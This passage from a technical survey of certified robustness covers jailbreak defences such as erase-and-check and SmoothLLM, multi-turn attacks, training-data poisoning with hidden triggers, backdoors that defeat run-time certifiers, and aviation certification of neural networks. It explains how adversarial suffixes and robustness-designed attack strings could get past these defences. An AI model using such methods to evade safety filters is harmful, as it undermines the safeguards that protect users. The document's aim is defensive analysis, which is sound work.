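| Medical questions, cubes of ±0.05 | 37.96% | 62.57% | 28.49% |
| Medical questions, boxes around variants | 61.57% | 82.24% | 28.74% |

The smallest cubes give excellent verification results but are almost useless. For the medical filter, they contained only 10 of 11,209 new variants. The verifier proves boxes around variants far less often than the smallest cubes, but more often than the larger cubes, and the boxes also contain more new variants than the larger cubes do. The last column overstates their coverage, because it includes boxes that the verifier couldn't prove and because the new variants came from much the same generators as the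 variants used to draw the boxes. A request phrased quite differently would probably fall outside the boxes.

Some sentences inside a box have the wrong label. Asked to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", a chatbot produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which isn't a question about machines. Two people checked 50 such rephrasings of robot questions and judged that 20 and 24 per cent, respectively, no longer had the right label. Across all 290 variants they checked, they agreed poorly about which labels were wrong. If a box contains mislabelled sentences, a proof over it guarantees that the filter gets them wrong, just as certificates for MNIST digits could guarantee errors on digits that people read differently.

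For a filter, these errors are false alarms, which Casadio and colleagues consider tolerable, but they aren't rare. Training on the boxes raised the share of robot questions the filter caught from 91.3 to 98.6 per cent, and the share of altered ones from 71.9 to 94.7 per cent. On the unaltered test set, though, the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 95.7 to 85.0 per cent. If half of that test set is robot questions, as in the full dataset, the filter went from wrongly flagging about 4 per cent of the other sentences to about 17 per cent.

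### Bounds through the language model itself

Verifying the language model as well would remove one gap. *Zonotopes* are a common tool for this. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of adjustable line segments. Unlike plain intervals, it captures the dependence between quantities that share an input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses zonotopes to bound the scores of all 50,257 possible next tokens in GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. This takes about 18 seconds per sample on one processor core.

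That network is large for verification but tiny for a language model. The running time doesn't show how large a perturbation the bounds can certify. The perturbations are also small changes to embeddings, so the guarantee covers a synonym only if its embedding lies within the permitted distance.

Long texts make the bounds looser. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) describes an early test on a GRU, a network that reads text one character at a time and updates a running state. The test measured how far one character's embedding could provably move without changing a later prediction. When 128 or more characters lay in between, the simpler of two methods certified nothing. The other, a zonotope that tracked dependence from step to step, still certified radii of 0.042 to 0.115 at a distance of 1,024 characters, but took 135 seconds instead of 3. An attack found no way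 to change the prediction within a radius of 10 when the character was at least eight positions back. The test used six samples, but the roughly hundredfold gap suggests that loose bounds, rather than a fragile network, keep the certified radii small.

### Erase-and-check

The discreteness of text can also make certification easier. If an attacker may change up to two words of a 20-word sentence, with five synonyms for each, there are only 4,850 possible altered sentences, and a computer can test them all.

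Aounon Kumar and colleagues used this in 2023 with erase-and-check, which protects against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks add a string of odd-looking tokens after a harmful request. Erase-and-check runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on, up to the last d tokens. It flags the prompt as harmful if the filter flags any of these versions.

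The proof takes one line. If the attacker added at most d tokens at the end, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so a filter that recognises the original request will catch the attack. This holds however the attacker chose the tokens. The guarantee requires that the filter recognise the original request and that the attack only add a limited number of tokens in the expected place.

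Certified accuracy therefore equals the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts. Using Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified 92 per cent of harmful prompts against up to 20 added tokens. The procedure wrongly flagged 6 per cent of safe prompts. A shortened version can trigger a false alarm even when the full prompt would not, as when "How do I kill a process in Linux?" is cut to "How do I kill".

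The filter must run 21 times per prompt when the added tokens come last. For a 40-token prompt, it must run 611 times if the added tokens may form one block anywhere, and 10,701 times if three added tokens may be scattered anywhere. The guarantee does not cover attacks that reword the request without adding anything to it.

### SmoothLLM and the fragile attack

SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues also published in 2023, protects the chatbot without a prompt filter. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some of the characters in each, and gets the model's answer to every copy. A classifier classifies each answer as a jailbreak or not, and the user receives one that agrees with the majority.

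This works because the strings that optimisation finds tend to be fragile. The certificate depends on the stronger assumption that an attack *always* fails once at least k characters of its added string have changed. The probability that random changes hit at least k of those characters can then be calculated by simple counting.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with 7 billion parameters, starting from 500 harmful prompts. It didn't hold. The success rate fell roughly exponentially with the number of changed characters and then levelled off above zero. For one attack on Llama 2, their fitted curve is

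success rate ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which never drops below 1.3 per cent. They replace "always fails" with "succeeds with probability at most ε".

Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example aims to stop 95 per cent of attacks. The prompt has 240 characters, of which the attacker added 100, and SmoothLLM changes 24. With ε = 0.05, the curve gives k = 6. The chance that at least 6 of the 24 changes land in the attacker's string is 97.8 per cent, so each copy is safe with a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 92.9 per cent. They suggest ten copies, but by their formula three would meet the target, with 98.5 per cent, and ten would give over 99.99 per cent.

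That last figure is too optimistic to trust. Voting only helps if the copies of a single attack fail independently, but the curve is an average over many attacks. Suppose one string in twenty still works after nearly any change, and the others always fail once changed. The average is still 5 per cent, yet an attacker who finds a string that keeps working will beat the vote almost every time, however many copies there are. To use the certificate properly, the defender would need an ε for a string nobody has seen yet.

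The threat model also leaves out attackers who design their strings to survive random changes. Attacks that rephrase the request in ordinary language survive these changes better than odd-looking strings do, and would need a larger k. The defence also multiplies the computation needed for every answer by the number of copies, even for innocent users.

An average is the right measure when nobody is attacking the model. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, study typos and format changes in prompts for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their certificates bound how far the scores move under random changes, with a stated probability. These bounds could be useful for accidental errors, but not against an attacker.

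### Votes over changed words

CluCERT certifies a label against a given number of replaced words. It belongs to a family of methods that hide most of a sentence and take a vote over many random choices of which words to keep. If a sentence has n words, the method keeps s of them and the attacker changes d, the attacker's words all stay hidden with probability C(n − d, s)/C(n, s), where C counts the possible selections. The vote can shift by at most the remaining probability:

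Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s)

For a 20-word text with 4 words kept and 2 changed, Δ is 0.37, so in a two-class task the winning label needs more than 87 per cent of the votes. With 3 words changed, it would need more than 100 per cent, so no certificate is possible.

Wang and colleagues get larger radii in two ways. They multiply Δ by γ, a factor between 0 and 1 that measures how stable the meaning is when substitutes fill the hidden positions. They also group the altered sentences by meaning and count only the votes from the largest group. They report better bounds than earlier methods with less computation, including on mathematical word problems.

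CluCERT's synonym substitution and its discarding of votes both weaken the argument for its certificate. The argument requires a changed word to have no influence once the method has hidden it, but CluCERT fills the gap with a synonym of the word it hid, so a different word can bring in a different synonym. Khilji and colleagues showed that discarding some of the votes can make smoothing certificates false, because an attacker can also affect which votes are kept. Before either step, a language model picks out the most important words, and the certified radius applies to that shortened text. The certificate therefore assumes that replacing a word doesn't disrupt the selection, the synonyms or the grouping. That may often be true, but an attacker would try to make it false.

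### Conversations

Some attacks are spread over several messages, each harmless on its own. If every turn is safe with a probability of at least p whatever the attacker does, k turns are all safe with a probability of at least pᵏ. For p = 0.95, this bound is 60 per cent after ten turns and 8 per cent after fifty. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) proves that the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, since turns may be independent.

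Liu and colleagues' main extra assumption is "safety persistence": at every turn, with probability at least β, the conversation stays safe and keeps a fixed fraction of its distance from the unsafe region. The bound then becomes βᵏ, which they present as an improvement when β is larger than p. But every turn that meets this condition is also safe, so β can't exceed the true worst-case probability of a safe turn, and it can exceed p only if p underestimates that probability. In the experiments, they estimate β from a sample of conversations, which may not include the worst attack.

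A second idea is to group conversations into clusters and bound the risk of staying in a cluster separately from the risk of moving between two. This does improve the guarantee, from 12 to 24 per cent in the paper's example of 20 turns with three moves.

In tests on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the observed safety rate was always above the bound, by 19 to 30 percentage points in the highlighted comparisons. The formal guarantee covers only messages that differ from a reference message by at most a few character edits. The gradual attacks that motivate the work consist of entirely new messages, so the guarantee does not cover them and the experiments provide only empirical evidence.

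### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with the examples a model learns from. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, defend against this by splitting the training data into separate parts and training one model on each, so that a changed example can affect only the model trained on it. The models then vote on every token.

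A certificate can guarantee *stability*, meaning that the output doesn't change at all, or *validity*, meaning that the attacker can't cause a particular harmful output. Suppose that 100 models give 60 votes to one token, 30 to another and 10 to a harmful one, and that each changed example can corrupt at most one model. Corrupting 15 models could produce a tie between the top two tokens, so stability holds against 14 changed examples. Making the harmful token tie for first place requires corrupting 25 models, so validity holds against 24. Validity is usually the property that matters, since starting an answer with "To" instead of "You" is harmless.

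Longer outputs are harder to certify because changing one token alters the context for all later ones. Ghitu and Wicker certify the validity of an AI agent's tool calls, such as a command to transfer money, when an attacker has modified up to 0.5 per cent of the dataset. For models trained on human preferences, they certify stability over eight tokens. In practical tests, the defence cut the success rate of hidden triggers from 40–48 per cent to below 6 per cent.

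Of the recent certificates for generated text, this one makes the weakest assumptions. It holds even if attacks aren't fragile and the dataset isn't clean to begin with, but it requires the parts to be really separate. If every model starts from the same pretrained network, poison in that network's training data reaches all of them. Every model in the vote also has to run for every answer, and Ghitu and Wicker call the resulting delay an open problem.

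### Can anyone prove a general AI system safe?

All of these certificates cover small pieces of behaviour. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious approach with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. The verifier could check each plan an AI proposes before anyone carries it out, so the proof needn't cover the network's weights. It could also prove a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out entirely. Their argument against relying on tests is the same as the general argument for certificates, with the added concern that even a single failure of a powerful system may be too many.

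Andrew Dickson replied to this line of thinking in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the model behind it is accurate. For the threats people worry about most, no accurate enough model exists, and better theorem provers wouldn't help much because the difficulty is in stating the theorem. For example, whether a new DNA sequence could harm people depends on biology that nobody can simulate in enough detail, and nobody can define harm in a form that a verifier could check.

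Supporters accept that every guarantee is relative to a model of the world. They propose making that model cautious enough to allow for everything that might plausibly happen, and starting with limited tasks where engineers already have good models. But as in neural network verification, fewer true statements can be proved when the bounds are looser. A model of human society loose enough to be trustworthy would probably include some harm among the possible results of almost any action.

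Dickson seems to be right so far about general-purpose chatbots. Two people couldn't agree on which rephrasings still asked whether the user was talking to a machine, and that is far simpler to judge than whether an answer is harmful. Erase-and-check has a complete proof only because it defines "harmful" as whatever its filter flags. But the objection is much weaker where the inputs are physical quantities and experts can state the right answer, as they could for most of the properties of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal looks most promising for systems like those, and an AI that writes controllers or software for them could submit a proof along with its work.

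## An aircraft maintenance network and the rules for using certificates

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, has a neural network that estimates the *remaining useful life* of a part such as a bearing, so that mechanics can replace the part when it is worn instead of on a fixed schedule. The network's inputs are physical measurements, and engineers can partly write down its correct behaviour. In 2023, Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a joint study of the network, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA). Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving properties of a system, and they include neural network verifiers. EASA's summary describes the network's use as ground maintenance, where people have time to check a doubtful estimate.

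The network is convolutional and uses ReLUs. It reads a window of measurements from several sensors, taken at successive times, and returns a single number. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) provides trained networks, test data and properties so that others can test their verifiers. The annual verification competition uses three networks from this work.

### Proofs around individual readings

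The network has no classes, so the properties limit how its estimate may change. Ladner and colleagues list three kinds in the competition:

- **Robustness:** the estimate stays close to its original value when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by up to a set amount, between 5 and 40 per cent.
- **Monotonicity:** the estimate moves in the right direction when readings shift by 5 to 20 per cent. For example, signs of heavier wear should not lengthen the estimated life.
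- **If-then:** when the readings lie in given ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range.

If the network estimates 500 hours, a robustness property might require every input in the perturbation set to produce an estimate between 450 and 550. This applies what Casadio and colleagues call "standard robustness" to one output. Like those of the ACAS Xu networks, the if-then properties require engineers to know roughly what the right answer is.

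Engineers would like monotonicity to hold for every pair of inputs. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replaced global properties like this with local ones around the points of the test set. Fixing one input of each pair makes the problem much easier, but it can miss errors. Suppose the estimate is 500 hours at a test point, 400 after a 5 per cent increase in wear and 450 after a 10 per cent increase. Comparing each of the later estimates with the test point finds nothing wrong, because both are below 500, even though the estimate rose from 400 to 450 as the wear got worse. Kirov and colleagues left for future work the question of how well the local properties approximate the global ones.

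Kirov and colleagues combined abstract interpretation, which can prove that a property holds, with simulation-based falsification, which runs the network on many concrete inputs to look for a counterexample. Interval arithmetic is a simple form of abstract interpretation. They report that the combined approach can be applied to the maintenance network, but according to EASA's summary, the tools need further development to handle larger models and more inputs.

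Even a proof at every test point would leave most of the input space uncovered. Suppose ten readings can vary and each proof covers a tenth of each reading's range. One proof then covers one ten-billionth of all combinations, and a million non-overlapping proofs cover 0.01 per cent. Real readings cluster in a small part of the space, so the proofs may cover a much larger share of the inputs that occur in practice. Estimating that share requires representative data, which a verifier can't supply.

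### Two meanings of certification

In aviation, certification normally means a regulator's approval of a product, which covers the whole system, including its sensors, its computer and the people who use it. A mathematical certificate covers only one network's behavior around one input.

Collins wanted proofs because the usual evidence for aircraft software works badly for neural networks. Engineers normally trace each piece of code to a requirement and show that their tests run all of the code. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, points out that no individual weight corresponds to a requirement, and that tests can easily run all of a neural network's code without revealing unintended behaviour.

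Cofer, who works at Collins, divides the search for unintended behaviour into three parts. *Generalisation* concerns new inputs between the training points, *stability* small disturbances around those points, and *robustness* inputs near the edge of the intended operating conditions. The local robustness that verifiers prove is therefore closest to what aviation engineers call stability.

Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper* (March 2024) gives guidance on what an applicant should show. The table compares some of its objectives with what a verifier can contribute. The last row comes from EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities.

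| Question for the applicant | Evidence that EASA expects | Possible contribution of a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Do the data represent real use? | Data sets that cover the whole range of operating conditions | Little |
| Do small input fluctuations matter? | Checks across that whole range, including edge cases | Proofs around chosen inputs |
| Does the network cope with adverse conditions? | Tests with, for example, snow, fog, unfamiliar inputs and adversarial cases | Local proofs and new adversarial cases |
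| Does the shipped program match the trained network? | Checks of every conversion and of the final hardware | Proofs that specified properties still hold |
| Does the system keep working in service? | Monitoring for changing data, attacks and incidents | Little, unless it runs in service |

The ForMuLA proofs mainly address the second row, though the monotonicity results also give some evidence about whether the network behaves as intended. The study used statistical methods to assess data quality. Assessing the data separately makes sense, because a network trained on data from the wrong kind of bearing could pass every stability check and still give useless estimates.

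The fourth row covers rounding problems that can make a network behave differently when run from how it was proved to behave. EASA lists fixed-point arithmetic and Winograd convolution among the changes an applicant may make after training, provided the outputs stay within stated tolerances. Winograd convolution also produced the most misclassifications in Jia and Rinard's attack on certified images. EASA also expects applicants to check differences in hardware and mathematical libraries, unless they verify all the network's properties on the final platform. It says graphics processors need separate guidance, partly because the timing and order of their operations can vary.

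### From the test set to new inputs

Certified accuracy only estimates the probability that the network will classify a new image correctly and the verifier will certify it. The standard-width CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 competition, for example, has a certified accuracy of 66.04 per cent at an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255. For a new image from the same source as the 10,000 test images, the probability is therefore about 66 per cent, with a sampling error of roughly one point either way.

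A network that passes every test can still have a nonzero failure rate. If the true failure rate were p, the network would pass all n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. Passing 10,000 tests without a failure therefore supports a failure rate below 0.03 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Supporting a rate below one in a million at the same confidence takes about three million tests without a failure.

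These calculations hold only if conditions stay the same. A new bearing supplier or a sensor mounted in a different place could invalidate them for the maintenance network. An attacker can also change the inputs, and we can't estimate from the original test set how often that will happen.

Clavière, in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, describes work at Collins on replacing statistical estimates of generalisation with mathematical guarantees. One simple way to get such a guarantee uses Lipschitz constants. Let f(x) be the network's estimate and g(x) the true value, and suppose that every possible input x lies within distance h of a test point t. Then

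|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(t) − g(t)| + (L_f + L_g)h

where L_f and L_g limit how fast the estimate and the true value can change. A verifier can bound L_f, but L_g has to come from knowledge of the physical system. The test points also have to be close together. Twenty values for each of five inputs make 3.2 million combinations, while twenty values for each of twenty inputs make about 10²⁶.

This is one reason to start with small networks. Cofer proposes allowing networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs even in the most critical functions, if the applicant can show by proofs or extremely dense testing that they have no unintended behaviour. Cofer expects complex networks, such as those that process images, can't yet meet that standard. For functions whose failure would have only minor effects, black-box testing might be enough.

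### Certifying each input at run time

A system can run a verifier on every input it receives instead of relying on test-set estimates. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) describes a system that returns the network's prediction if the verifier certifies the input at radius ε. Otherwise, the system abstains and turns to a fallback, such as a person or a simpler program.

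This works even if an attacker has already altered the input. If the change was at most ε, the original lies inside the perturbation set around the received version. The certificate then proves that the network would give the original the same class, though that class may still be wrong.

Computing a certificate adds almost no delay for a Lipschitz network, but some of the slower methods take many minutes. A mechanic can wait that long for an estimate of a bearing's life, but a car has to recognize a road sign much faster.

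An attacker can also deliberately make a system abstain. Let d(x) be the distance from an input x to its nearest adversarial example. Moving x a distance of ε straight towards that example reduces the remaining distance to d(x) − ε. If d(x) is at most 2ε, the new input has no certificate at radius ε. A system that must keep answering under attack therefore needs inputs that are robust at twice the radius it certifies.

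In the two-input network from the first section, the point (0.6, 0.2) has a certificate at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, because the nearest tie between predictions is 0.15 away. Moving each number by 0.06 to (0.54, 0.26) leaves the prediction unchanged but puts the nearest tie only 0.09 away, which is within the limit, so the system would abstain.

Lorenz and colleagues studied a stronger attack that requires access to the training process or the training data. The attacker plants a *backdoor*, a hidden response to a particular mark in the input. In their tests on MNIST, the mark was a white 4 × 4 pixel patch in the upper left corner. An attacker who controlled training could make the certificates fail on marked digits by adding a term to the loss. One who could only add data could make the network's answers on marked digits unstable by adding 1 per cent more examples, with the mark and random labels.

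The table gives the percentage of test digits for which the verifier proved the prediction stable, whether or not it was correct. All the networks had certified training.

| ℓ∞ limit | Attacker controls training: no mark | Attacker controls training: mark | Attacker adds data: no mark | Attacker adds data: mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.1 | 61.5 | 98.4 | 49.2 |
| 0.02 | 97.1 | 14.6 | 97.2 | 33.8 |
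| 0.03 | 96.3 | 17.0 | 96.3 | 45.9 |
| 0.04 | 95.6 | 10.5 | 95.6 | 84.7 |
| 0.05 | 94.4 | 20.5 | 94.8 | 93.6 |

Results on images without the mark look normal, so a buyer who tested only ordinary images would not notice the backdoor. Lorenz and colleagues also tried existing backdoor defences, which had little or no effect.

At the two largest limits, 0.04 and 0.05, adding data barely reduced the number of certificates, but most of those certificates must have been for wrong answers, because these networks' accuracy on marked digits averaged only 8.8 per cent across the five limits. A run-time system would accept those answers, which may be worse than abstaining.

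Frequent abstention can overload the fallback. If a prediction and its check take time c and the fallback takes time F, the average time per input is c + aF, where a is the share of inputs on which the system abstains. Suppose c is 5 milliseconds and the fallback is a person who needs 5 seconds. With the abstention rates at 0.05 when the attacker controls training, the average rises from about 0.3 seconds for ordinary digits to 4 seconds for marked ones. Lorenz and colleagues describe an app store whose human reviewers can't keep up after an attacker puts the mark into a widely used software library. In a self-driving car, a sticker on a road sign could force the driver to take over.

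Another approach is to check the network's plans. Cofer describes a collision-avoidance demonstration with a Boeing network and a test aircraft. A separate program predicted the paths of both aircraft and could switch from the network's plan to a backup planner's. The team also tested a deliberately defective network.

Collins also used the verifier Marabou to analyse Boeing's collision-avoidance network. Collins found that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Verification before flight can find such errors, and a monitor during flight can limit the harm from those that verification misses. The monitor needs an accurate prediction of where both aircraft will go.

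### Do the rules require a proof?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The threats that providers must address, where appropriate, include adversarial examples and poisoned training data. But the article doesn't require a mathematical certificate or set a minimum certified accuracy. A provider could offer certificates as evidence, or rely on other measures such as attack tests and monitoring.

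These duties do not yet apply. An amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026).

The Act affects aircraft indirectly through Article 108, which amends the EU's main aviation law so that future aviation rules take the high-risk requirements into account. In November 2025, EASA responded with NPA 2025-07, which it describes as proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to individual areas of aviation.

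EASA's technical guidance is also changing. Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or work with them, and EASA says it is not yet definitive. EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03 in June, which adds advanced automation and techniques such as reinforcement learning. The consultation closed in August.

Issue 02 does not make formal methods compulsory. For robustness in adverse conditions, it calls them a "promising" means of compliance but notes that they appear to be limited to local evaluations. It comes closest to requiring them for the shipped program, where EASA expects "specific verification methods (e.g. formal methods)" to be necessary to show that conversion has preserved the network's properties, though even there formal methods are only an example. EASA's September 2026 conference paper describes the evidence authorities should look for, including robustness testing, without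 mentioning formal proofs.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, covers how to choose, apply and manage formal methods when assessing the robustness of neural networks. A company that follows it will use formal methods, but the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Aviation's own machine learning standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is still in development, according to Kirov's 2026 keynote, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*.

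Few deployments that rely on these proofs are publicly documented. ForMuLA demonstrated methods, and the collision-avoidance work was a test. In *EASA Closes In on First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected EASA's first approvals of AI systems to cover runway overrun alerts, then traffic detection, but this does not show that either system would use mathematical certificates. Companies may also use verifiers internally without publishing the evidence they give to regulators.
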